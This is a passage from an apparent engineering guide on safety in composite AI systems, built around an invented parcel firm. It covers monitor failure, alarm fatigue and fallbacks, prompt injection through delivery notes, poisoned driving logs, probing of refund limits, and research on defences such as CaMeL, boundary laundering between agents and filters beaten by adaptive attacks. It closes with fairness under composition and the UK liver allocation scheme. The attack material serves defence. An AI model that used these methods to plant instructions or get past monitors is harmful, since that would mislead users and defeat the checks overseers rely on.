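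The figure measures the quality of a simulation grid. Software simulates airflow by dividing the space around an aircraft into small cells, which must be especially fine near the skin, where friction slows the air. With all components active, 98% of the aircraft's surface had suitable cells, compared with 85% without the symbolic constraints. The test covered 312 aircraft surfaces, with results averaged over three repetitions.

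Removing two learned parts did more damage (23 and 18 points). The figures come from an earlier paper by the same company, MSBAI, and from a grid generator that it has since replaced. They are reasonable evidence that written constraints helped to produce better grids. They don't show how many dangerous actions the rule engine would stop, because nobody counted them.

### When the same cause defeats the component and its check

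Suppose a controller makes an unsafe decision once in 1,000, and its monitor misses one in 100 of those. If the misses are independent of what caused the unsafe decision, one decision in 100,000 gets through. Now suppose that a tenth of the unsafe decisions have a cause that also defeats the monitor, such as a dirty sensor that both rely on. The monitor still misses 1% of the rest, so the rate becomes

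0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109

or about one in 9,200, nearly eleven times as many.

| Invented case | Unsafe decisions that get through, per million |
|---|---|
| No shared causes | 10 |
| Shared cause in a tenth of unsafe decisions | 109 |
| The same, with a monitor ten times better on the rest | 101 |
| Shared cause cut to one in 100 unsafe decisions | 20 |

Removing shared causes of failure helps a great deal, while improving the monitor's accuracy barely helps. Ordinary testing can hide the effect of shared causes. If testers plant only faults unrelated to the dirty sensor, they will measure a miss rate of 1%, although the monitor misses 10.9% of unsafe decisions in operation.

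The parcel firm's nine-hour rule has this weakness because it uses the same forecast as the optimiser. Checking the shift against the slow estimate from road distance would avoid the travel-time model's errors, but not errors in the road map, which both estimates use. If the map still shows a closed bridge as open, both estimates will be too low. The clock and the van's position reports don't depend on the model or the map, so they make a better check, but only after the van has left.

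Engineers disagree on how much to invest in making checks different from the components they supervise. Grosvenor and colleagues want checks that fail in different ways from the proposer, and warn that a second language model often shares the first one's training lineage and blind spots. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's article, reports that dividing resources among diverse versions can raise or lower reliability. In Sha's analysis, a simple and reliable core matters more than the degree of diversity. For the van, comparing a clock with a fixed limit is both simple and different from the component being checked. When a firm has to choose, the shared-cause arithmetic favours spending on separate sources of information before a more sophisticated check on the same data.

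### Why people stop responding to alarms

A monitor can also fail by raising too many alarms. Imagine a million decisions, of which 100 are unsafe. The monitor detects 95% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. It raises 95 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.94% of its alarms are real. If p is the share of unsafe decisions, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms is

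p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

When the share of unsafe decisions, p, is tiny, the false-alarm rate, f, must be tiny too. For half the alarms to be real here, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 safe decisions.

More than 99% of this monitor's alarms are false. Investigating each one takes time, so operators learn to dismiss them without looking. If the alarm halts work, they also have a reason to switch it off. False alarms can also lead designers to weaken a check, as Uber did with its one-second delay before braking.

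One remedy is to send the alarms to a second check before they reach a person. If this check has the same error rates as the first and makes independent mistakes, about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half are real. The two checks together miss about ten of the 100 unsafe decisions, whereas the first check alone misses five. The firm has to decide whether to accept these extra misses in exchange for alarms that people take seriously.

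The second check can be slow because it examines only about 1% of decisions. Delay varies widely between kinds of check. AgentSpec took about 1 to 3 milliseconds to evaluate its conditions, compared with the 10 to 25 seconds its agents took per task. Checks that ask a person or a language model take longer. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026) measured delays in a system that drafts damage reports on medical devices, described in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*. Rules that check the input took under 20 milliseconds, while comparing the meaning of the generated statements with the source took 16.6 seconds per chapter.

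In tests with 100 runs for each component, the input rules caught every missing requirement. Pattern matching caught 83% of invented dates, numbers and other structured details, and the comparison of meaning caught 72% of invented statements. The checks were not removed one at a time to see how much each contributed to the whole system.

Another remedy is to match the response to the problem's severity. Sigloch and Benzmüller's system produces no report if mandatory information is missing, but only warns about minor omissions. GURU's rules can block an action, lower its priority, start a fallback or call a person. In the parcel system, an impossible forecast could trigger the slow estimate, while an unusual but possible one could add ten minutes to the planned shift. Only routes that then broke the limit would need another search, and the system would alert the dispatcher to very few of them.

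Graded responses still require human work. Sigloch and Benzmüller timed one expert on three reports with their system and three without it. With the system, total time was 30% lower, but the final review took twice as long.

### Treating the fallback as a product

Every false alarm that triggers an automatic fallback exposes people to the fallback's own risks. In the example above, the fallback would run 10,094 times per million decisions. Suppose that each unsafe decision would cause an accident if the monitor missed it, and that the fallback causes an accident once in every 100 uses. There would be 100 accidents without the monitor and about 106 with it, of which 5 would come from unsafe decisions it missed and 101 from the fallback. If the fallback caused an accident only once in 1,000 uses, the total with the monitor would be about 15. The monitor's detection rate is the same in both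 cases, so the firm cannot use that rate alone to decide whether to install the monitor.

The Cruise car's pull-over manoeuvre, which dragged a pedestrian, was a fallback that suited most collisions but not that one. A less serious problem occurs when a fallback can handle one fault but not many at once. The parcel firm's slow estimate, for example, works when one address doesn't match. But if the travel-time model crashes at 06:30, every leg needs a slow estimate, so all 30 routes go to the dispatcher for review at once. The slow estimates also lengthen the planned shifts, so the rule set may reject most of the routes before she receives them.

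The firm can find this out by giving the fallback its own owner, requirements and tests. It could replan past delivery days, including the busiest, with the travel-time model switched off, and record how long planning took, how many parcels had to wait and how many routes needed a person. It should also run the fallback on a few ordinary mornings, since staff who have never used it will make mistakes the first time. The tests should cover a failure of the monitor too. If the rule set gives no answer, the system should not release any routes automatically, but urgent medicines still have to reach patients. A few fixed medicine routes, which drivers have already timed in heavy traffic, would give the firm a simple fallback that needs no forecast or optimiser.

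Finally, the firm has to decide when normal operation resumes. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) notes that in the traditional design the simple controller keeps control permanently once it takes over, and adds a way to switch back and retrain the learned controller on its mistakes. A parcel firm cannot run on fixed medicine routes for ever, but returning to normal as soon as the travel-time model responds again could make the system switch back and forth all morning. The firm could instead wait until the model's forecasts have matched the vans' logged times for a full day, and have the dispatcher approve the return.

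## Securing the paths between components

Tests on ordinary delivery days show how often a check fails by accident, but an attacker looks for inputs that make it fail and can keep trying. If a check misses 1% of attacks and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). An attacker who learns from each failure will usually need fewer attempts.

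Combining techniques gives attackers more ways to compromise a system, because they need to mislead only the weakest component if the others use its output without checking it. The parcel firm's optimiser doesn't process delivery notes, but a customer can still influence it by writing a note that misleads the language model whose output it uses.

*SoK* (2024), an early survey of threats to compound AI systems, also covered flaws in the software and hardware that the models run on. *Cascade* (2026) describes how attackers chain such flaws, for example by crashing one part of a pipeline to weaken the protection of the rest. At the parcel firm, an attacker could crash the travel-time model to overload the dispatcher with reviews, so that she misses a bad route. The firm therefore has to defend its fallbacks too.

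### Ways into the parcel system

The delivery note is an attacker's easiest way into the system. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model should treat only as data, and the model follows them. All the attacks described here are invented. A note could contain an instruction to record an ordinary parcel as urgent medicine. If the firm puts the whole morning's notes into one prompt, an instruction in one note could also change other customers' fields.

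The travel-time model uses traffic data, some of which comes from the public. Someone who files false reports of congestion can change the ranking of routes without producing an absurd forecast. If the two best routes take 30 and 32 minutes, adding three minutes to the first makes the optimiser choose the second, and a 33-minute forecast doesn't look wrong. Customers can also change the optimal route without affecting any forecast. A shop that falsely claims to accept parcels only between 9:00 and 9:15 forces the optimiser to plan the rest of the route around that window.

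Data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from, works more slowly. Suppose 5% of the drivers' logs for a district overstate the driving time by an hour, and the retrained model fits the logs closely. The average rises by three minutes, and the middle estimate rises only to the time that 47% of genuine journeys exceed, instead of 50%. The high estimate is more vulnerable. About 5% of genuine journeys would exceed it instead of 10%, and once more than a tenth of the logs are false, the attacker can raise it as high as they like. The nine-hour rule would then reject safe routes.

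An attacker can also learn a rule's threshold by watching what the rule accepts. Suppose the firm automatically refunds claims for lost parcels up to a secret limit below £1,024. A customer who halves the range with each claim can find the limit to the nearest pound in ten claims, then stay just under it. Restricting the number of claims per account slows the search. Staff can also check a random 5% of the claims below the limit, which gives them a 64% chance of examining at least one of any 20 such claims.

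### Following untrusted data to privileged actions

The team can find these paths on the map of interfaces that it drew for the hazard analysis:

1. Mark each source of data as trusted or untrusted.
2. Follow the untrusted data through every component that uses it.
3. List the privileged actions it can reach, such as spending money, releasing private data, changing a model or sending out a van.
4. Cut the paths that the system doesn't need, and guard the others with checks that the attacker cannot influence.

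Data is untrusted if someone outside the firm's control could have written or altered it, even if nearly all of it is genuine. The untrusted label must stay with the data when a component processes it. For example, a delivery time is still untrusted after the language model has put it into a structured field, because it depends on what the customer wrote.

| Source (invented) | Privileged action it can reach | Cut | Guard |
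|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery notes | Sending a message that contains a door code | The model that reads notes cannot send messages | Messages go only to the number on the account |
| Public traffic reports | Choosing a route | The firm ignores reports from new accounts | A cap limits how far reports can move a forecast |
| Drivers' logs | Releasing a retrained travel-time model | Drivers' devices cannot edit past logs | The firm compares logs with the vans' recorded positions |
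| Refund claims | Paying a refund | New accounts get no automatic refunds | Staff check random claims below the limit |

The principle of least privilege shortens this list by giving each component only the access it needs. The model that reads notes doesn't need the customer database, and the optimiser doesn't need names or door codes. *Designing Secure AI-based Systems* (Schneider, Saha and colleagues, 2024) collects 16 guidelines on architecture from the research literature, including one to control access to a model's outputs and identify everything that uses them.

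Schneider and colleagues also examined 42 publications on AI from organisations including NIST, the US standards institute, and found no guidelines for designing the architecture of an AI-based system. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has since named prompt injection as the most significant risk for AI agents. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) likewise cites prompt injection's first place in OWASP's list of vulnerabilities in language-model applications. The ranking helps a team decide what to examine first, but the team still has to work out which paths between components to cut.

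Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* for the more practical idea of adjusting checks to an operation's sensitivity and circumstances. They propose three tiers. Reading open data needs only a basic check of the data's source. Changing something in the user's own workspace needs a quick confirmation if untrusted data is involved. Irreversible or externally visible actions, such as payments, need full checks and multi-factor approval. Tallam and Miller, who work at the security company SentinelAI, do not report testing these tiers.

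### Separating reading from acting

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) assumes that a language model may remain vulnerable to these attacks. Once the model has read untrusted input, the surrounding system must make it impossible for that input to trigger a harmful action. The paper describes six ways to do this, each limiting what the agent can do.

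| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Steer the choice towards the wrong item, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside data | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which another step combines with the rest | Get the attacker's own document misclassified |
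| Dual language model | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Supply a false value |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Change the data that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the step that comes before the removal |

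The parcel firm's note reader suits the map-reduce pattern. If the firm makes a separate call for each note, no customer can alter another customer's fields. The reader should have no tools, and its output should be as restricted as the job allows. For example, the earliest delivery time could be one of 28 half-hour slots and the door code a short string of digits. Neither field has room for an instruction, but a free-text field for "other remarks" could carry a malicious one to any language model that reads it later.

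The dual-language-model pattern helps when a later step needs the text itself. The planning model refers to the text only by a variable name, without reading it, and ordinary software inserts the contents when the action runs.

### Tracking where each value came from

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which builds on this pattern. A privileged language model sees the user's request but no untrusted data, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python for an interpreter to run. When the plan needs a fact from an untrusted text, a quarantined model without tools extracts it and the interpreter stores it as a variable. As Nikolaou and colleagues explain, each value carries a label that records its sources and who may read it. Before each action, a policy checks the labels and allows or refuses the action.

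In an invented example, the dispatcher asks an assistant to text the customers on one van's route their delivery details, including door codes, using the phone number in the note if there is one. A malicious note contains an instruction to send every door code to a stranger. The planning model never reads the note, so the instruction can't change the plan. But the note could also give the stranger's number as the customer's own, and the plan would then send that customer's door code to the stranger. A policy that blocks sending door codes to any number taken from a note can prevent this.

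CaMeL checks each action only when the plan reaches it, so a plan can fail halfway through. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before anything runs. Their system converts the plan into a finite set of states, and a program called a model checker examines every possible path through them. It can test a rule such as "never disconnect a computer before the incident team approves". If a path breaks the rule, the planning model receives that path as feedback and tries to repair the plan. The conversion simplifies loops, so the check can reject some safe plans.

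Labels protect data only if the software applies them correctly. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a flag starts as "true" and a program changes it to "false" only if a secret bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the flag as secret only if the program changes it. If the balance is high, the flag stays "true" and public, so anyone who can read it learns that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues wrote their own interpreter, with machine-checked proofs that it rules out this kind of error.

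### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, messaging, banking and travel software. The attacks are hidden in data that the agent reads. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL blocked nearly all attacks in its original tests, with comparable task performance. Later tests support the claim about attacks more than the claim about task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, found that CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks.

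| Source of the result | Tasks | Completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallam and Miller, citing the original work | AgentDojo | 67% | Not stated |
| *SecureClaw* | AgentDojo | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |
| Garby and colleagues, policies on | Banking only | 37.5% | None in the completed runs |
| Garby and colleagues, policies off | Banking only | 66.7–70.8% | 5 of 622 |

The tests used different models and set-ups, so the rows don't give a single figure for how much the policies reduce task completion. The two banking rows are the fairest comparison, because Garby and colleagues used the same two models for both. Turning the policies on nearly halved the number of completed tasks. A strict policy forbids untrusted data from reaching a sensitive action, but many tasks require this. For example, a user may ask the agent to pay a bill when the amount is in a file.

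Planning before reading stops many attacks without any policy. In the banking tests, 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack needed an action that the plan for the user's task would never contain. In the other 47, the legitimate plan already contained actions that the attacker could use, so the defence depended on tracking the data. An attacker could get around the planning step in one case, when the policies were off and the task was to read a file and follow its instructions, because the agent wrote a plan that could carry out whatever instructions the file contained.

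With its checks on, Garby and colleagues' own agent completed 75% of the banking tasks on GPT-5.2. The margin of error is about 19 percentage points because there were only 16 different tasks. The agent completed this many partly because its plans can explicitly allow certain untrusted values to reach a sensitive action. Each plan includes these exceptions before the agent reads any outside data.

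CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026). Tallam and Miller estimated in 2025 that checking ten emails could take more than ten seconds, assuming one to two seconds per model call. They also warn that a company with hundreds of tools would have to maintain a policy for each. All these results come from benchmarks, so they don't show how often staff in a working office would find a task blocked.

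### When secure agents make an insecure system

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tests whether protecting every agent with CaMeL also protects the system they form. In its example, a coordinating agent asks a database agent for information about job applicants, then asks a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. An attacker has hidden in the database an instruction to email the information to an outsider.

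The first two agents treat the database's contents as data, and their plans don't change. The coordinating agent then includes the summary in its message to the notification agent, which treats the message as its user's instructions. Its planning model therefore reads the hidden instruction and adds an email to the outsider. Each agent has followed CaMeL's rules, but untrusted data has become trusted in passing from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering".

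They also prove that the problem affects almost any hierarchy of agents. Suppose an agent can use a tool that returns untrusted data. If it has a subordinate, a user's request can make the agent put that data into the subordinate's instructions. If it has only a superior, the superior can receive the data and send it back in a second request. The proof assumes only that users can ask agents to use their tools and pass on the results.

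The remedy is to give each message between agents two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other carries data with its labels, and the receiving agent's planning model cannot see its contents. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, running 949 attacks against each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the two channels. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL on each agent involved boundary laundering.

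These attacks did not adapt to the defence, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the benchmark may be too easy for the newest models. The two-channel version also inherits the gaps in CaMeL's tracking. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the second channel lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points. No policies were active in any of these tests, so the figures exclude the policy overhead that Garby and colleagues measured.

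The parcel firm could make the same mistake without using agents. If it put a customer's remarks in the instructions it gave a second language model for writing a text message, that model could not reliably distinguish the firm's words from the customer's.

### Filters that try to recognise attacks

A filter looks for attacks in the incoming text and removes or blocks them. Filters are often easy to add and need little computation, and they let the agent change its plan when it learns something new. The best results are strong. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) reports a success rate below 1% for attacks that people had designed to fool its filter. *PIShield* (2025) found that its detector missed few attacks even when the attacker optimised the text against it, partly because text that controlled the model more effectively was also easier to detect.

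In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) independently tested 12 published defences and broke them all. Their attacks succeeded in over 90% of attempts against most of the defences, although the majority of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the defences tried to make the user's request stand out from the untrusted text. Standard attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded over 95% of the time.

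*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker less help. A language model revised each attack six times, with only each version's success rate as feedback. The table shows the results for three filters protecting GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model.

| Filter | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
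| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |

The same method got only 4.6% of attacks past PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the underlying model matters as well. PIGuard and ProtectAI also removed harmless text that the agent needed, which reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed by between a quarter and a half on every model. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models.

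Two other structural defences reduce performance by at most seven percentage points. Progent restricts the agent to actions that fit the user's request, and ROPE accepts a sensitive value only if it can trace the value back to the user. *AutoDojo* has four authors who also developed ROPE, so ROPE's result would benefit from an independent test.

Attacks succeeded most often when the user's request was vague. With the PIGuard filter in place, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user had specified the whole task, but in 54.2% when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said. An attack in such a document can look like an ordinary item on a to-do list, so the filter has nothing to recognise.

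Structural defences therefore suit tasks that the firm can define in advance and where a mistake can't be undone, such as releasing a door code. A filter makes more sense for open-ended work where an error is easy to correct, such as drafting a reply that a clerk will read. A filter can also add a layer in front of a structural defence, but the firm shouldn't give the agent more access because the filter is there.

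### False values that look genuine

None of these defences can verify that a plausible value is true. A forged delivery time fits a typed field and contains no instruction for a filter to find, and a fixed plan will still use it. CaMeL can record that the value came from an untrusted source and block its use in a sensitive action, but if a policy allows that use, the system treats the value like any other. Least privilege limits the damage a forged value can do but does not detect it.

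Only two of 1,296 attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the contents with a different payment request. The agent could have blocked these attacks by refusing to make payments based on a file's contents, but then it couldn't have done what the user asked. The original CaMeL evaluation also included a successful attack on this task.

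Digital signatures help if the attacker has to impersonate someone. They let the parcel firm confirm that a log came from a particular driver's device and that nobody altered it on the way. If the driver entered a false time, the firm can detect it only by comparing the log with another source, such as the van's position, and only if the driver cannot change that source too.

A request to redirect a parcel needs the same kind of check. The new address may be real, correctly formatted and on the van's route, and still belong to a thief. Before changing the delivery, the firm can ask the customer to confirm it through the phone number already on their account. It should not use a number given in the request, and should refuse to redirect parcels for a few days after anyone changes the number on the account.

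## Testing the ethical behaviour of the whole system

A rule against redirecting parcels for a few days after a customer changes their phone number protects people from theft but inconveniences anyone who has just moved house. Whoever wrote the rule decided that the protection was worth the inconvenience. A composite system contains many such decisions, and the teams that made them may never have compared them.

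### Where the value judgements sit

People make value judgements when they choose what a learned component should predict and which data and labels to train it on. Suppose the parcel firm trains a model to predict which customers will miss a delivery. If drivers record a miss whenever nobody answers within a minute, the model will treat people who walk slowly or live on the fourth floor as unreliable.

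In a rule, the ethical judgements are in the thresholds and exceptions. A rule that gives pharmacy parcels priority does not help someone whose relative posts them the same medicine. In an optimiser, the ethical judgements are in the weights of the objective. If the optimiser minimises total minutes of lateness, delivering to one customer an hour late counts the same as delivering to 60 customers a minute late.

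One component can amplify another's error. Suppose the firm has few driving logs from a new housing estate, and the travel-time model overestimates each stop there by three minutes. On a busy day the vans have no room for 50 of the 1,000 parcels, and the optimiser postpones those with the longest predicted delivery times. If the stops are otherwise alike and the estate has at least 50 parcels, all 50 postponed parcels will be from the estate.

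Another component can partly cancel the effect. A rule that no parcel may be postponed twice would limit each delay to a day. But the rule doesn't mention the estate, so a team that later removed the rule to save fuel would have no reason to expect longer delays there.

### Fair parts can make an unfair whole

Suppose the firm offers same-day delivery only to customers who pass two automatic checks, one on the address and one on payment history. Each check passes half of group A and half of group B. In group A, the same people pass both checks, so half are offered the service. In group B, the two results are independent, so only a quarter are offered it.

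A tester who ran each check on every customer would find no difference between the groups. The difference appears among the people who reach the second check, which passes everyone left from group A but only half of those left from group B. For each group,

P(pass both) = P(pass first) × P(pass second, given a pass on the first)

The groups are certain to get equal results if both factors are the same for each group, so a tester should measure each stage on the people who reach it.

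Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved more general results. They mostly use individual fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances. Let D(u, v) measure, from 0 to 1, how much two people differ in ways that matter for the task, and let p be each person's chance of a favourable outcome. A fair component satisfies

|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

In Dwork and Ilvento's running example, advertisers compete for one space on a web page. Suppose, with invented figures, that two people are equally qualified for a job and an employer bids to show each of them its advert 80% of the time. A seller of household goods bids 50% of the time for one of them, a likely buyer, and 10% of the time for the other, and it wins whenever both advertisers bid. The job advert then reaches the likely buyer 40% of the time (0.5 × 0.8) and the other person 72% of the time (0.9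 × 0.8), although the employer treated them identically. Dwork and Ilvento prove that, except in trivial cases, any two competing tasks can produce this kind of unfairness from fair components, however ties are settled.

Group fairness compares averages between groups, and composition can make those averages misleading. One of Dwork and Ilvento's examples can be adapted to parcel delivery with two attempts. In one district, half the homes are certain to receive the parcel on each attempt and the other half have a 50% chance. In another district, every home has a 75% chance. The average chance of having received the parcel is 75% in both districts after one attempt, but after two it is 87.5% in the first and 93.75% in the second. Comparing the districts would show a new inequality, even though the second attempt has narrowed the gap between every pair of homes with different chances.

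Averages can also hide unfairness. If the seller targets new mothers, fewer women than men see the job advert. The employer can restore the balance by bidding more for women, but the extra adverts go mainly to women the seller isn't targeting. The overall rates for men and women then match, but new mothers are still less likely to see the advert. The employer may be unable to detect this, because it may be illegal to collect data on who is a parent.

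### When fairness carries over

Dwork and Ilvento also give conditions under which fair components do make a fair system. When tasks compete, the system can pick one at random, with the same odds for everyone, and run only that task's component. Each person's chance of a favourable outcome is then a fixed fraction of what the component alone would have given them, so the gaps between people can only shrink, but fewer people get a favourable outcome.

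If people need only one success from several independent attempts, the success rates matter. Let a and b be a person's chances at the first and second attempts. The gap between two people after both attempts is

(1 − a(v)) × (b(u) − b(v)) + (1 − b(u)) × (a(u) − a(v))

If everyone has at least a 50% chance at each attempt, both multipliers are at most a half, so the combined gap cannot exceed the larger of the two original gaps. For example, if one customer has a 60% chance at each attempt and another has 50%, their overall chances are 84% and 75%, and the gap falls from 10 points to 9. If their chances at each attempt are instead 20% and 10%, their overall chances are 36% and 19%, and the gap grows from 10 points to 17.

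Limited places need different treatment, because accepting one person uses up a place that another could have had. If the firm has 40 same-day slots and considers customers in the order they apply, people who hear about the service early have an advantage, however fair the check is. Dwork and Ilvento propose shuffling the full list of candidates before applying a fair check, which requires knowing the list, or at least its size, in advance. They also prove that no fair method exists when somebody hostile can control the order and the number of candidates is unknown.

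### Setting ethical limits by rule or by example

Engineers can also try to limit what each component may do. In *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, Rossi and Mattei (2018) describe two ways to specify these limits and illustrate each with a system they helped to develop.

The rule-based system represents both a person's preferences and the ethical priorities as sets of conditional statements, such as "if the car is a convertible, prefer red". Each set ranks the possible decisions, and the software measures the distance between the two rankings. If the rankings are close enough, the system follows the preferences. If not, it works down the person's ranking until it finds a decision that is an acceptable compromise. People have to set the thresholds for "close enough" and "acceptable", so they still have to judge how much deviation to allow even when the ethics are written as rules.

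The other system learns the limits from examples. A parent marks films as suitable or unsuitable, and a recommender learns one policy from those marks and another from viewers' ratings. A designer sets a parameter that controls how closely the system follows each policy, from only the learned limits to only the ratings. Examples can cover cases that no written rule covers, but the system may generalise from them wrongly. At intermediate settings, a high enough expected rating could also outweigh the limit.

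Rossi and Mattei warn that combining systems is risky, even when each stays within its ethical limits, unless engineers can derive something about the whole from the properties of the parts. In an invented example, the parcel firm lets its address matcher hold back at most 5% of a district's parcels for checking, and lets its optimiser postpone at most 5%. If both reach their limits on different parcels, 10% of the district's parcels are late. The firm can fix this by setting a limit for the whole district and dividing it between the components. That is easy for percentages that add up, but much harder for a requirement such as treating similar customers alike. Rossi and Mattei describe finding a general method for this as a research goal.

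### How the UK allocates donated livers

A composite system helps decide who receives a donated liver in the UK. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible, introduced it in March 2018 for livers from brain-dead donors. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the aims as gaining more years of life from the available livers and reducing deaths on the waiting list.

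Under the written rules in *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2026), patients who will not live long without a transplant come first, in order of waiting time. For most other adults, the UK system uses statistical models. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe one model of survival on the waiting list and one of survival after a transplant, both built from registry data. The two models together use 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* The difference between their predictions is the patient's Transplant Benefit Score, and the rule is to offer the liver to the patient with the highest score.

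There was a good case for this design. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation in which ranking patients by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life.

The choice of what to predict puts younger patients at a disadvantage. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the models count survival only over the next five years, because longer follow-up data wasn't readily available. Suppose a younger patient would live three years without a transplant and 30 with one, while an older patient would live one year without and 12 with. The younger patient gains 27 years and the older one 11. With a five-year cap, the younger patient's gain falls to two years and the older patient's to four, so the older patient goes first. A patient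 group objected to the cap on these grounds in 2015, three years before the scheme began.

In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (*The Lancet*, 2023), Attia, Rowe and colleagues raised concerns about the score's transparency. The same researchers, working with others, then modelled the effect of age using records from Edinburgh's transplant unit and synthetic data (*The Lancet Healthy Longevity*, 2024). Patients' scores differed by age, although the severity of their liver disease did not.

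| Median prediction | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The predictions for survival after a transplant are almost the same, so nearly all the difference in score comes from how long patients would survive without one. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need. Ranking by need is a defensible policy, since a patient with two years left has more time to receive another liver than a patient with nine months. But it differs from maximising years of life, one of the scheme's stated aims. Short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data might also make the predictions inaccurate, according to the modelling study.

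Extending the cap wouldn't necessarily put the youngest patients first. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* (2026) compared patients who did and did not receive a transplant, over a period much longer than five years. The survival gain was 4.9 years at ages 18–29, 6.4 at 30–49, 6.3 at 50–69 and 3.7 at 70 and over. Recipients and non-recipients may have differed in other ways, so the figures are only a rough guide to the transplant's effect.

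NHS Blood and Transplant rejected a claim in the *Financial Times* that younger patients could not score high enough, however ill they were. In a reply that Narayanan and colleagues print, it said that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three financial years, and another 285 through other routes. These figures show that the score did not exclude younger patients entirely, but judging whether they had an equal chance would require knowing how many were waiting and how ill they were. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites a BBC report that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than those over 60.

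The evidence of overall benefit is less clear than the simulation suggested. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025) found that 6% to 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year they joined. The range before the scheme was 10% to 11%. However, Narayanan and colleagues cite follow-up studies that found the scheme saved more lives than its predecessor.

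Another fault was visible only in the combined models' output. The scheme had separate models for patients with and without liver cancer, and changing a patient's record from "no cancer" to "cancer" could raise their predicted survival on the waiting list. As a result, cancer patients rarely received livers under the score in its first three years. Narayanan and colleagues point out that this fault was hard to see in the models' coefficients, and that finding it required running simulated patients through the system. NHS Blood and Transplant revised the score in October 2022.

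Other parts of the system can offset the score. NHS Blood and Transplant later gave priority to patients whose chronic liver disease suddenly becomes critical, many of whom are in their thirties or forties, according to Royal Free Hospital's *Survival against odds*. Transplant centres also choose who receives livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped. The liver-disease charity PSC Support, in its *Response to the NLOS Review* (2025), asked the health service to keep that arrangement until the service had shown that a revised score was fair. If the service moved those livers to the national ranking before then, patients with low scores could lose their other route to a transplant.

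PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response with other patient groups, also asked for quality of life to count. One patient who waited over three years described "existing" rather than living. The official review was complete by December 2025. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, named Ian Rowe, a co-author of the critical studies, as one of two people leading the changes.

### Testing delays by district

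The parcel firm can look for similar problems in its own system. It starts by naming the groups that its decisions could affect, such as districts, people in flats and people who write delivery notes in a second language. It also has to define what counts as a delay. If the firm measures lateness only against the promised time, it can make a slow district look punctual by promising later deliveries there. It should also measure the time from order to delivery.

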